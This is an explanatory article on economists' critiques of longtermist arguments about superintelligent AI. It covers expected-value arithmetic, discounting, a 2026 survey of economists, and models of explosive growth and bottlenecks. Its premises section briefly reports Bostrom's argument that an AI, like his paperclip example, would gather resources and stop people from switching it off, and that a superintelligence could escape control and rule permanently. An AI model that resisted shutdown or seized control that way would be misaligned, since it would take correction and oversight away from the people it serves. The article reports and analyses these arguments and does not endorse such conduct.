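# Economists' critiques of longtermist arguments about superintelligent AI

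## What is the longtermist argument about superintelligent AI?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future deserve great weight in decisions people make now. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the term in 2017 for a set of ideas that had no name. Its best-known application concerns superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Longtermists argue that such a system could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Because so many people could live in that future, they consider preventing this one of the most important things anyone can do today. Philosophers developed the argument, but economists have both attacked and defended it because it concerns how to spend scarce money under uncertainty. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) includes supporters and critics from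 philosophy, economics and several other disciplines.

The argument concerns existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanent rule by AI systems, with people alive but powerless, would be such a loss.

### The premises

The argument runs in five steps.

1. Superintelligence is possible and may come soon, perhaps within decades.
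2. It may escape human control.
3. Humanity would then lose its whole future, including all the generations still to come, whose lives matter as much as present ones.
4. Present action can lower the chance of this.
5. Even a small cut in the chance of so large a loss is worth more than most other uses of the money, so this work should take priority over most present needs.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to assemble the first three. He defined superintelligence in 1998, and the economist Naudé (2022) still uses that definition in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. The idea that machines might quickly overtake people is older. Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines taking control in 1951, and in the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI ability grows rapidly as AI systems improve their successors. Economists more often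 speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do the tasks essential to the economy and so change growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, treats this as the same thing as superhuman general AI, although a system might be able to run an economy without beating the best humans at everything.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that people could lose control of a superintelligent AI. He starts from the premise that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. In his toy example, a system whose only aim was to make paperclips would therefore have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

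Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated probabilities for these two steps in *The Precipice* (2020). He gave a 50% chance of human-level general AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, for a combined risk of 10% over the century, as Shulman and Thornley set out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces his caveat that readers should take only the order of magnitude from such figures. His book came out two years before ChatGPT. Shulman and Thornley also report a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2059. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI causes extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment.

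### Bostrom's calculation

The premise about future generations gets its force from arithmetic. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some action cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the action is worth

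10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

a hundred million of them. In all but one case in 100 million, the action makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The calculation also leaves open whether anyone knows how to produce such a cut, or at what price. Bostrom posits the 10⁻⁸ and works out what it would be worth.

He regards 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure because it leaves out space settlement and conscious digital minds. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) include both in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Their scenarios range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate the expected total even when they are unlikely. A 0.01% credence that biological humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and keep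 10¹⁴ as a check for readers who doubt that humanity will settle space.

### From a large stake to a priority

Greaves and MacAskill also give the fullest version of the last two steps. They answer the objection that the effects of present actions fade over time by pointing to what they call persistent states, conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world has entered them. Extinction is one, since humanity would not evolve twice. Rule by a superintelligence could be another, because such a system could copy itself, monitor the whole of society and never age. If people today can change the odds of the world entering a good persistent state rather than a bad one, the effect of their actions does not fade.

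The longtermist argument about AI can also appeal to the many people who doubt that it is a loss if someone never comes into existence. For them, extinction is terrible chiefly for those it kills. But an AI takeover might leave a huge population behind, of people or of AI systems with moral standing of their own, and one can care how well those lives go without any view on whether more people would be better.

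Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much it costs to lower the risk, so they rely on judgment. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying these figures, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 10⁻¹². If there would be 10²⁴ future lives, spending $100 does as much good as saving a trillion people. With 10¹⁴ future lives, it does as much good as saving 100. They compare this with insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

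The ranking reverses if the inputs are low enough. They consider a case in which the risk is 0.001%, spending $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, and 10¹⁴ lives are at stake. Each $100 then saves an expected 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call this combination of inputs unreasonable, but admit that the point is contentious and list cost-effectiveness numbers of this kind among the weakest parts of their case. The paper gives readers who don't share their sense of what is reasonable little reason to adopt it.

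Greaves and MacAskill conclude that strong longtermism is true, the view that long-term effects usually matter most. Plain longtermism is the weaker view that such effects carry great weight. By their definition of the strong version, in the most important decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good there than in the near future. "Far" can mean anything more than about a century away. The decisions they have in mind are a society's choice of how to spend money on any cause it likes and a person's choice of career. They also argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the sacrifice is comparatively minor.

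### Three conclusions that need separate defences

Three claims need different support: that AI could be catastrophic, that we should spend a great deal on preventing such a catastrophe, and that governments should base their policies on the far future. It is easy to move from one to the next without providing that support.

The case for spending on AI safety can rest on a large risk to people alive today, or on almost any risk if there will be enough future people. Greaves and MacAskill's own inputs show how far apart these two claims are. On the main estimate, AI safety beats bednets by about 40 trillion to one, and that advantage comes entirely from future people. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, and suppose the catastrophe would kill them all, a 10⁻¹² reduction in risk per $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets save. Raising the risk from 0.1% to Ord's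 10%, with the other guess unchanged, increases this to 0.8 lives per $100, about thirty times what bednets save.

Shulman and Thornley base their position on this gap. They think the risk from AI is serious and that governments should spend much more on reducing it, and they argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports this for the sake of people now alive. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would have governments impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Their criticism is friendly, since both want longtermists to succeed in politics, but it shows that someone can accept the first two conclusions and reject the third as a guide to public policy.

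### The economist's tools

Economists bring a small kit of ideas to all this, and most of the disputes turn on how to use it.

Expected utility is the oldest idea in the argument. In one gamble, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and collects 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, and n has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet nobody would pay much to play. Naudé recounts Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 solution, which is that people value money by its utility, the benefit it brings them, and this rises more slowly than the dollar amount. If utility follows the logarithm of the prize and the player has no other wealth, the gamble is worth exactly $4.

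The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At γ = 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and at γ = 2 it does a quarter as much. Curvature makes gambles over one person's money less attractive, but it doesn't reduce Bostrom's 10⁸, because his sum counts lives, and the last life counts as much as the first. Greaves and MacAskill add that aversion to risk in total welfare would if anything strengthen their case, since work against catastrophe resembles insurance.

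For benefits that arrive at different dates, economists use the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + γg.

Here r is the yearly discount rate on consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. The second term accounts for growth making later people richer, so an extra dollar benefits them less. With δ at 1%, γ at 1.5 and g at 2%, the rate is 4%, and $100 a century from now is worth about $2 today.

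Richer people gain less from an extra dollar, but that is no reason to count their lives for less. Only δ discounts future welfare itself, and at 1% a year it makes a life a thousand years from now count for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive δ would defeat their argument. They rely on the principle, stated by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. Economists disagree about whether policy should follow this principle.

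The value of a statistical life is the dollar value of preventing one death, inferred from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. In US policy it is about $10 million. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion could cut AI risk by the same one in 100,000. If the catastrophe would come within present lifetimes and kill everyone, some 340 million Americans would value that cut at $100 each, or $34 billion in total, even with no weight on people not yet born. This estimate is only as reliable as the guess about what $1 billion achieves.

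Finally, economists think at the margin, asking what the next dollar would do rather than what the average dollar has done so far. For example, by 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million and searched over 99% of the sky for the largest asteroids near the Earth's orbit. Greaves and MacAskill calculate, using their main estimate of the number of future lives, that each $100 of that money added 500 million expected lives. Each $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would add about 300,000, less than 1/1,500 as many, because most of the search is already done.

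The longtermist case for AI safety is also about marginal value. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes the standard argument as one about the present marginal value of reducing a few risks, in a small set of choices. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote about strong longtermism, the one major foundation with a focus on superintelligence was spending under $30 million a year on it. They are not sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted 10% of its output to the best long-term projects.

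### Where the objections land

Growth economists mostly dispute premise 1, that superintelligence may come soon. They usually point to bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that stay scarce and so limit total output however cheap the others become. Growiec thinks human thinking was the bottleneck of the industrial age and that AI will remove it. Sceptics expect other bottlenecks to slow the change, and some doubt, for similar reasons, that AI can improve itself at explosive speed.

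Some economists who study incentives and rational choice object to premise 2, about loss of control. Naudé argues that today's systems maximise utility only inside small, well-specified worlds and therefore pose little threat of takeover. He calls existential risk from AI science fiction for now, though he wants economists to study it. Doubts about forecasting apply to premises 1, 2 and 4, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to estimate the danger or the effect of spending to reduce it.

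Critics who favor discounting dispute premise 3, the claim that future lives count in full. Critics who charge longtermists with fanaticism object to the multiplication in premise 5, which they say lets a tiny probability of an enormous benefit override every ordinary consideration. Others object to premise 5 because money and political attention have other uses, and because a policy that slows AI delays whatever growth and medicine AI would have brought.

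An economist can raise several of these objections and still want action on AI risk. Growiec holds, against the longtermists, that discounting leaves a distant catastrophe with little weight in today's decisions. But he still puts AI risk among humanity's top priorities, even for someone who cares only about people alive now, because he expects transformative AI within one to four decades and thinks extinction is the default result.

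## What do economists think of it?

Most economists have never written about the longtermist argument, and those who have disagree about which premise fails, or whether any does. The best evidence of what the wider profession thinks is indirect. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists how AI would affect growth and jobs, but not whether it might kill everyone.

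### Four positions

William Nordhaus of Yale and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, both Nobel laureates, doubt the arguments' empirical premises. Nordhaus has searched economic data for signs that information technology is about to raise growth dramatically, and found few. He also disagreed when the Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth over a decade or so. Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Neither view establishes what will happen later. Eric Maskin of Harvard told the same pollsters that he was uncertain, because AI would most likely raise growth a great deal eventually but might take more than ten years to do so.

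Wim Naudé wants economists to study existential risk, but he rejects the longtermists' reasoning, especially its reliance on tiny probabilities of a vast loss.

Charles Jones of Stanford supports large spending on AI safety, even without counting the benefits to future generations. He finds that the amount people alive today would pay to lower their own risk of death can justify spending far more than the world does now.

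Jakub Growiec of the Warsaw School of Economics thinks the danger is close. He and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on "p(doom)", a common shorthand for the odds that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. Faster, Please! reports that they define it more narrowly, as the chance of human extinction once superintelligent, transformative AI has arrived. The overall risk is therefore their figure multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives.

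### The survey of March 2026

Nobody knows how many economists hold each position, but the survey by Karger and colleagues shows how many share the expectations about AI that the argument starts from. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, several universities and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate prediction, and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

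Respondents first divided their probability among three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
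- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI researchers finish in months or days what used to take years, and robots can work in any home or factory.

These scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people use it. An ability counted only if AI could match a human's cost and reliability, and respondents were told that regulation or social norms might delay adoption. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

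They then forecast the American economy, once based on their overall view of the future and once for each scenario, assuming it came true. In the table, growth is the yearly average for 2045–49, and participation is the share of adults in 2050 who have a job or are looking for one. Both columns give medians.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress | Growth: overall / if rapid | Participation: overall / if rapid |
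|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

The economists' overall forecast is close to the average growth of 2.4% over 2021–25. It is higher than most official and private forecasts, which typically put growth at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Rapid progress would raise growth to 3.3% in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, leaving the economy a quarter larger in 2050 than in the overall forecast. That is a big change, but the United States grew faster between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast came near the 30% a year that some writers on explosive growth discuss.

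Even in their overall forecast, economists expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.0% in 2030, partly because the population is ageing. In the rapid scenario, they expect it to fall to about 59% by 2030 and 55.0% by 2050. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect by comparing that 55.0% with the 59.2% that economists forecast for 2050 under slow progress. Applied to about 270 million adults, the 4.2-point gap is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. The median economist still expects unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, but the unemployment rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work.

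In their written explanations of why machines that outdo people at most tasks would change so little, economists mostly pointed to delay. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity after they arrived. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, trade wars and falling immigration. The economists were far from sure of their numbers, though. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist gave an 80% range from 1.0% to 7.0%.

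Karger and colleagues also tested Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve and largely agree on the economics. They split the total variance of the economists' forecasts for growth in 2030 into its sources. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given AI scenario accounts for 78.7% of the variance, and their uncertainty about which scenario will occur accounts for another 4.9%. The remaining 16.4% comes from disagreement between economists. Of that, 16.1 points come from disagreement about how the economy would respond to a given level of AI, and 0.3 points from disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The gap is wider for labor force participation in 2050, where these two sources account for 39.7% and 0.2% of the variance.

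This result counts against the common assumption that sceptical economists would change their minds if they took AI progress seriously. Two economists can agree that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still expect very different economies. But each scenario combines many abilities, so two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may have different machines in mind, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations described broadly similar machines. They also concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data that the survey displayed beside each question.

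The sample is a bigger worry for anyone who wants to know what economists in general think. The team contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds. Ninety economists finished, and 69 remained after checks on their qualifications. Of these, 43 work on growth and technology, 24 work on AI, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The 69 were also younger and more often European than the economists invited, although adjusting for experience and region made little difference to the results. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on AI safety, paid for the study.

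### Extinction is missing from the polls

No one appears to have published a poll of economists on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a lesser catastrophe. Thousands of AI researchers have answered such questions. AI Impacts reports in the *FAQ* on its survey of them that at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each of its two types of question on extinction. The most likely source of comparable figures from economists is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of monthly surveys whose respondents include economists, computer scientists and people from AI companies.

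In the March 2026 survey, extinction comes up only where respondents explain their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists listed existential risk from AI, along with war and social collapse, among the extreme outcomes that could affect growth, particularly if AI progressed rapidly.

Economists' growth forecasts don't show how likely they think extinction is. Because a median is only the middle of a range, an economist who gave extinction a 5% chance could still forecast median growth of about 2.5%. A 5% risk, which is also the machine-learning researchers' median estimate, could justify a great deal of spending. The median economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1.0% in the late 2040s under rapid progress. That figure is an upper limit on the chance of collapse by then only if respondents counted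 futures with no economy left to measure, and nothing shows that they did.

### Why so few economists have written about it

Ilan Noy and Shakked Noy, economists sympathetic to longtermism, are puzzled that their colleagues contribute so little to it. In *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics* (2022), they blame the way the profession judges research. Constrained choice, strategic behaviour and decisions over time are standard topics in economics, and organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, have long recommended an economics PhD as training for longtermist work.

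They attribute this to what the economist George Akerlof calls "hardness bias", an excessive preference for mathematics over verbal argument, for numbers over interviews and case studies, and for clean estimates of cause and effect over description or prediction. They credit these standards with making economists careful about causes, but object that economists reject evidence that falls short of them even when a question is important and no better evidence exists.

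Superintelligence is hard to study by these standards. Economists who want to measure a causal effect need past cases, and there are none. Theorists earn credit for mechanisms that hold very generally, so they gain little from studying how one country should govern its AI laboratories. Expert forecasts, which longtermists use heavily, are considered soft evidence. Tenure and promotion reinforce these standards because they depend very heavily on publishing in five journals. Noy and Noy conclude that longtermist research is a bad career move for a PhD student who wants an academic job. In 2022 they counted papers in which some of the most prominent economists took transformative AI seriously, and all were book chapters or unpublished working papers.

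They find the same habit in the economics of climate change, which has had decades to mature. In Nordhaus's influential model, the damage from warming is

D = αΔT²,

where D is the share of world output lost, ΔT is the rise in temperature since preindustrial times, and α is 0.00236. Three degrees of warming therefore costs about 2% of output, and six degrees about 8.5%. The formula is easy to work with, but it has no uncertainty about α and no room for a sudden collapse. Noy and Noy think economists left the worst cases out because they could not estimate them from past data.

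Noy and Noy say economists have done well where mathematics alone is enough. One of their examples is Martin Weitzman's 2009 result that standard cost-benefit analysis can break down when risks are catastrophic. If they are right, we should expect many elegant models of catastrophe but very little research on how likely it is or which policies would prevent it.

### Hard methods or plain disbelief?

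Noy and Noy also consider whether economists follow the interests of governments and bodies such as the World Bank, which haven't asked for longtermist research. They reply that most economists would easily choose a paper in a top-five journal over a large grant. Economists may also have never heard of longtermism, or have heard of it and rejected it. Noy and Noy suspect that most hadn't heard of it, but offer no survey to support this. They say little about the simpler possibility that economists have heard the claims about AI and find them implausible.

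The March 2026 survey gives that possibility some support. The economists surveyed thought moderate or rapid progress in AI more likely than not, but they doubted that even rapid progress would transform the economy. Someone who sincerely expects 3.5% growth from machines that outperform people at most tasks has little reason to write about an intelligence explosion, regardless of what journals reward. The expert panel's answers in February 2026 give similar support. Its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than the survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

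The field has also grown since 2023, and nobody has shown that the leading journals relaxed their standards in that time. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists work by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes on how AI with the wrong goals could win out in an evolutionary process, by Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang on how to use an AI that may not share its user's aims, and by Piotr Dworczak and Alex Smolin on when advice from such an AI is still worth having. In July 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and other economists organised a statement, "We Must Act Now", which hundreds of economists signed (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The signatories warn that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (quoted in Newsday). Publishing norms alone don't easily explain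 these developments, and better AI systems seem to have changed what economists consider worth their time.

Their choice of topics, however, fits Noy and Noy's account rather well. The new theory papers treat AI as an agent whose aims may differ from those of the person it works for, a problem economists have modelled for decades. News coverage of the July statement centres on jobs and the transformation of the economy, and *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy*, in The Next Web, complains that the statement proposes no concrete policy. The guide warns that papers on existential catastrophe "might be difficult to publish", since economists like to study trade-offs and extinction is an extreme case. The guide presents this as a guess and cites no rejected papers.

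Disbelief probably better explains economists' silence on explosive growth, since the growth expectations they have stated are modest. Publishing norms may explain more of their silence on extinction, because even economists who take the risk seriously have few accepted ways to study it. Polling economists about extinction would help show how much of that silence is due to disbelief and how much to publishing norms.

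## Could AI make economic growth explode?

American economic growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) thinks AI could well break that pattern. The case for this rests on ordinary growth theory, in which new ideas drive long-run growth because every factory can use the same better engine design at once. People produce these ideas, so the number of people limits how fast they arrive.

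For most of history, growth sped up because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1900, when richer families began to have fewer children and extra output no longer led to more people. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore it. An economy cannot use this year's profits to double its number of scientists by next year, but if AI could do a scientist's work, the economy could build more chips and run more copies of the AI.

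In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) summarise and extend Davidson's argument. They call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in a single year, roughly ten times the usual pace. Davidson gave this a 30% chance of happening this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even, but caution against putting much confidence in that figure.

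### How output could feed on itself

Growth economists usually write the production of ideas as

g_A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ.

A is the stock of useful ideas, measured by how much an economy produces from given inputs. Its yearly growth rate is g_A, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research raises the growth rate of ideas. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double that rate, because many of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If φ is 1, then once A has doubled, the same researchers produce half as much growth.

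For ideas to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ones. The growth rate of ideas is then g_A = (λ/φ) × g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32 for the American economy, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year.

Output in their model is

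Y = A × K^β,

where K is everything that investment can multiply. Today that mostly means machines and buildings, with β at about 0.3, because human workers do the rest. If AI and robots could do all the work, K would include the workers. Doubling every worker, machine and building should then double output, which makes β about 1.

Now suppose the economy adds 1% to both K and research effort. Output rises by β% directly, and by another 0.32% once the extra research has borne fruit. If the total is more than 1%, the economy can afford a larger addition next time, and a larger one after that. Growth therefore accelerates without limit when

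λ/φ + β > 1.

The sum is 1.32 when β is 1. At today's β of 0.3 it is only 0.62, and the economy can't simply hire more researchers. Automation doesn't have to work perfectly, since any β above 0.68 brings the sum above 1.

The kind of growth explosion AI could cause depends on what it automates. In the 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two cases. If AI automates all production of goods while ideas keep arriving at their old pace, the growth rate keeps rising but is finite at every date. If AI automates all research, output can become infinite by a particular date. Suppose ideas initially grow at 2% a year, and this rate rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. No real economy will reach infinite output,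 so the model must leave out some limit. The practical question is how far growth gets before that limit takes effect.

Aghion and colleagues also show that growth can explode without full automation. In one example, AI does half the tasks in production and half in research, and growth explodes under ordinary assumptions about how much ideas raise output. Philip Trammell later found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one. But the example works only if an economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another, which it can't do if the bottleneck argument is right.

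Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is that growth could explode even without new ideas, because the workforce itself could grow explosively if AI workers are cheap enough. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and calculate that hardware to match it costs about $15,000 per worker at current prices. An economy that invests at least 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, which is within the range of serious estimates, each worker costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper. They estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

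### Ideas get harder to find

In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. The philosopher David Thorstad collects such cases in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), and the most relevant to AI is the computer chip. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because the industry put more people and money into research as research productivity fell eighteenfold.

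AI systems that do research might avoid part of this problem. One reason ideas get harder to find is that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute, and a machine can absorb far more than a person. But Aghion and colleagues point out that being better at research does not increase the number of discoveries left to make. If the easy ones have already been made, AI would also have only the harder ones left to find.

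This objection to explosive growth is weaker than it sounds, because the model already includes falling research productivity. The 0.32 figure comes from the same research that Thorstad cites. Even if ideas were three times as hard to find, making λ/φ about 0.1, growth would still explode if β were above 0.9. Harder ideas prevent the explosion only if something also keeps β well below 1, so the objection depends on inputs that investment cannot multiply.

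### Bottlenecks

Suppose output depends on two equally important inputs, X₁ and X₂, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Below 1, the two mostly need each other, as a restaurant needs both cooks and waiters. At 0.5 the formula is

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂).

If both inputs equal 1, output is 1. If X₁ rises to 10 while the other input stays at 1, output rises to about 1.8. As X₁ grows without limit, 0.5/X₁ approaches zero and output approaches 2. Unlimited AI doing half of the economy's work would therefore only double the economy's output.

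Economists often call such scarce tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

The result changes if people can move between tasks. Once AI does the first task, the people who used to do it can take up the second, which doubles X₂ and makes output 4. Erdil and Besiroglu use this version. If 10% of tasks stay with people and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises tenfold if no one changes tasks and a hundredfold if everyone moves to the remaining tasks. The gain would happen only once, but a hundredfold rise spread over 20 years averages 26% growth a year.

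The dispute is over three quantities: the share of tasks that resist automation, how easily other tasks can substitute for them (the elasticity of substitution), and how long the change takes. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that bottlenecks could well prevent an explosion if a quarter of tasks resist automation and the elasticity is only a third. Output would then rise about eightfold, or 7% a year if the change took three decades. They think this unlikely, partly because studies of capital and labour find elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. But those studies measure how easily firms swap machines for workers, which includes automating more tasks when wages rise. The elasticity between tasks may well be lower, which would make the bottlenecks worse than these studies suggest.

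Automating almost all tasks does not guarantee fast growth. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income. Machine-made goods become so cheap that they take up little of what people spend, while the few things only people can do become expensive.

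*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much AI could speed up growth. It finds that automation accounts for most past growth, mainly because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. In the paper's projections, growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the past pattern of the whole private economy. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, when the last tasks holding back output are automated.

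Those projections differ enormously, and the historical data don't show which industry the future will resemble. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and it relies on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey quotes an earlier draft's projection of an extra 4% of output by 2040 and an explosion only some time after 2100. Coey thinks weak links largely explain why the two camps disagree. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that even the fastest scenario, with 13% growth by 2040, automates tasks too late, and expects at least 30% by then.

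### Land, energy and delay

Some inputs cannot grow with output however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that sunlight reaching the Earth could supply about a thousand times the energy people now use, and that people have built on 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Assuming no gains in efficiency, they conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before it hit these limits. Growth on this scale would change the world, but at 30% a year it would reach the limits in less than 18 years.

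Factories also take time to build. China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and peaked at about 15%. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help to build things faster, though China could copy existing technology, which is easier than inventing it, as the world would have to do.

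Governments may hold AI back too. Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, because the rewards for breaking the limits would be so large. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both abroad anyway. This example shows that it is hard to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence about how fast hospitals, courts and banks will adopt one at home.

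Economists most often object that AI would be adopted slowly. If output grew ten-thousandfold but the increase were spread evenly over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the increase would be that even or take that long. They think full automation would follow within 30 or 40 years of AI's first noticeable effect on the economy, and that most of the gain would come at the end, when AI removes the last bottlenecks. If they are right, we should expect a long period of ordinary growth whether or not an explosion follows, so ordinary growth is weak evidence either way.

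### Two early attempts to measure it

William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in a paper he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021. If cheap computing can replace other inputs, its share of spending should grow even as its price falls, capital's share of income should grow, and productivity growth should rise. If computing has to be used alongside other inputs, its share of spending should shrink as it gets cheaper. Nordhaus found few of the signs and concluded that a singularity was not near. However, his tests could detect an explosion only if it built up slowly enough to show in national accounts, and his data predate ChatGPT. His results are good evidence that ordinary computing was not leading to an explosion, but much weaker evidence about AI that could replace researchers.

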